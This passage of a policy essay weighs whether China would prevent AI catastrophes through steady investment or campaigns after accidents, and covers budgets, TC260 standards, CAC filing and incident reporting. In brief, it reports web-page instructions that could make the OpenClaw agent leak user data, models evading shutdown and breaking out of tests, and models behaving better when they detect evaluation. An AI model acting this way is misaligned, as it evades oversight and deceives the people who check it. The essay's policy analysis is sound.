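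There is no public figure for how much China spends on catastrophic AI risk. EconoTimes also found no figures showing how much money reaches independent safety researchers. The larger science budgets reveal little about this spending. The National Natural Science Foundation budgeted 41.86 billion yuan for its main research fund in 2026, 6.09% more than it spent in 2025, according to CGTN (2026), but the fund supports 18 categories of programs across the sciences. The national research program on "next-generation" AI opened a round of applications in June 2026, but applicants have to log in or contact the university to see the research topics, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026).

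The state could afford a serious effort. Half a percent of the foundation's research fund is about 209 million yuan. If a researcher costs 2 million yuan a year, including computing, that would pay for about 100 people, ten times as many as ByteDance is recruiting.

### The case for steady investment

Some authors see Chinese AI policy as patient, although they are mostly writing about AI in general. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, thinks Beijing is playing a "decade-long" game to supply the developing world with AI and set the global rules, and that this explains the tighter regulation and the willingness to slow the release of models. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the early enthusiasm for AI rules gave way to a calmer phase, in which the CAC keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates.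 In essays that Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* summarizes, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan similarly writes that the government has not given up on AI law but is adding AI provisions to other laws as it revises them.

China might invest steadily in preventing AI catastrophes, because security is a permanent priority for the party, which needs no accident to justify spending on it. However, officials still have to decide which dangers come first. In late 2025 the state think tank CAICT accepted that very advanced AI might escape human control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Preventing loss of control has been one of the principles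 of TC260's framework since the September 2025 version, which gives the danger some official standing, but there is still no published budget for it.

The filing system is another reason for optimism. The coal mine safety agency could keep working between campaigns because it already had staff, legal powers and a list of mines. The CAC also has staff and legal powers, and filing gives it a list of public AI services. So China would not need a new agency to make developers test whether a model helps with biological weapons. But filing does not cover models that a company uses only internally, and some of the most serious risks could arise before a model reaches the public. The CAC would need new powers, or pressure from party leaders, to inspect internal models routinely.

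The Five-Year Plan should also help, because it will still be in force after a scare has left the news. But a plan doesn't guarantee lasting effort. The New Socialist Countryside was in a five-year plan too, and Perry thought it might be losing momentum by the end of those five years. Ministries also find it easier to keep working on goals they can report progress on. The government has set numerical targets for AI adoption but has published no comparable target for catastrophic risk.

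A better argument for steady investment is that the work doesn't need many people. Fighting poverty took cadres in villages across the country, but preventing AI catastrophes mainly requires specialists, computing power and access to a small number of companies. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites an estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models, but the nine developers in the SemiAnalysis study make many of the leading ones. Beijing could deal with those nine without relying on layers of local officials. But such a small field has few officials whose careers depend on protecting its budget.

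### The case for a campaign

Angela Zhang has already published part of the argument for expecting a campaign, in her account of how leniency toward the internet platforms gave way to a sudden crackdown. The rest is mostly inference from pollution, mining and other policy areas.

Coal-mine deaths reminded leaders every week that the mines were dangerous. The risk of an AI catastrophe can grow for years without a disaster to alert them. Test results could provide some of the missing warning. Concordia AI, which runs a platform that tracks the risks of advanced models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold, though some of the rise may reflect new tests, since it had just launched a second version of the platform. The larger problem is that no official's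 promotion depends on these scores. If promotions did depend on them, officials and developers would have a reason to train models for the tests, much as provinces adjusted their death counts to stay under their ceilings.

Officials also get little credit for preventing something rare. Suppose a city with several AI laboratories has a 2% chance each year of causing a serious accident, and an expensive safety program would halve it. A party secretary who serves three years has about a 94% chance of leaving without an accident if the city does nothing, and about 97% if it pays for the program. The secretary's superiors would have a hard time telling the two policies apart. But they would see the new AI companies and data centers that the city could attract if it spent the money on those instead.

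National leaders face a similar temptation. In September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). An analyst quoted in *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) called AI a "core sovereignty capability" and said China was not receptive to a pause shaped by American companies. But China can reject an American pause and still pay for safety research, and better safeguards could help its companies sell their models abroad. Competition with the United States is therefore more likely to make Beijing resist limits on development than neglect safety research.

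OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became very popular in China in early 2026, is a test of whether AI risks get attention only after an alarming event. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak its user's data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the software's mascot. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the manual's title passed one million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.

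This looks like the start of a campaign, but the work that followed was steadier. TC260 produced a 90-page report on the safety of AI agents and proposed eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that agent safety was also one of six priorities in TC260's work plan for 2026. The alarm drew attention to a subject that was already part of the committee's routine work. However, OpenClaw's dangers were mostly data leaks and other everyday harms, and TC260's report concentrated on those, with only a few measures relevant to loss of control. After a deadly accident, leaders would face much more pressure to act dramatically than to wait two years for standards.

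Attention to international cooperation on AI risk has risen and fallen with diplomacy. China and the United States held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, then none for two years, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks. At their September summit they added a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next talks were due by November. Either government could cause such a freeze, so the gap is weak evidence of how steadily China would work on the problem at home.

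An AI accident outside China can also get Beijing's attention. TC260 took its examples of models evading shutdown and breaking out of tests from industry reports, and put them into national guidance without waiting for a disaster in China. This makes the campaign forecast somewhat less likely, because problems may appear first in the most advanced foreign models.

### What could a campaign do after an accident?

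A campaign could stop a dangerous online service quickly. The CAC could have a chatbot removed from app stores, as it did with Didi's ride-hailing app, or order the developer to switch off its servers. Party leaders could also extend the order to models that companies use internally, even if the filing rules exempt them.

A campaign could not recall a model that people have already downloaded. Many of China's best models are open-weight, so anyone can copy them and run them on their own computers. TC260 acknowledges in its framework that users can remove or weaken these models' safeguards, and that developers can't repair every copy. A campaign might get the model taken off Chinese websites, but copies abroad would keep running.

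Inspecting data centers would suit a campaign fairly well. The largest ones are hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity and thousands of specialized chips. Teams from Beijing could check who was using the chips and look for concealed training runs. They would also have less reason than a local government to protect an important taxpayer. The effect would last only if the inspectors came back or set up permanent monitoring. Otherwise a company could delay a risky project until they left, just as power plants could leave their scrubbers off between visits.

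A model's safety is harder to check than a power plant's emissions. TC260 notes that some models behave better when they can detect a test, so an inspector could watch a model pass every test and learn little about what it would do in ordinary use. A power plant can cheat an inspector in the same way, but monitors in its smokestack can measure the gas directly. Researchers have no equally reliable instrument for measuring a model's intentions.

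The state could also order engineers from rival AI companies to work together in an emergency, much as it sent doctors to Wuhan in 2020. They could trace an intrusion or build a filter within weeks. But the doctors who went to Wuhan already knew how to treat pneumonia. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a highly capable AI will stay under human control, and assigning more people to the problem for three months would not replace years of research. Taking the few specialists away from that research could delay it.

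Evaluators also need time to become competent and trusted. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that CAICT invited companies to register for its first batch of safety assessments of the year. A company that volunteers has to trust the evaluators with valuable secrets, and the public has to trust them not to pass weak models in return for money or as a favor to friends. A campaign could expose a fraud like the sale of fake test reports to Guizhou's coal mines, but building an honest testing service in its place would take years of reliable work.

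A campaign would probably do the most damage to candid incident reporting. Engineers are usually the first to know that a model has escaped a test or helped with an attack. If they expect a campaign to punish everyone involved, they have good reason to call the incident a software fault and fix it quietly. The solution is to protect people who report early, even when their own mistake caused the problem. A 2025 expert draft of a national AI law included protection for whistleblowers, but the government has not adopted it. The incident channel between China and the United States also depends on candid reporting, because Beijing can warn Washington only about incidents it has heard of.
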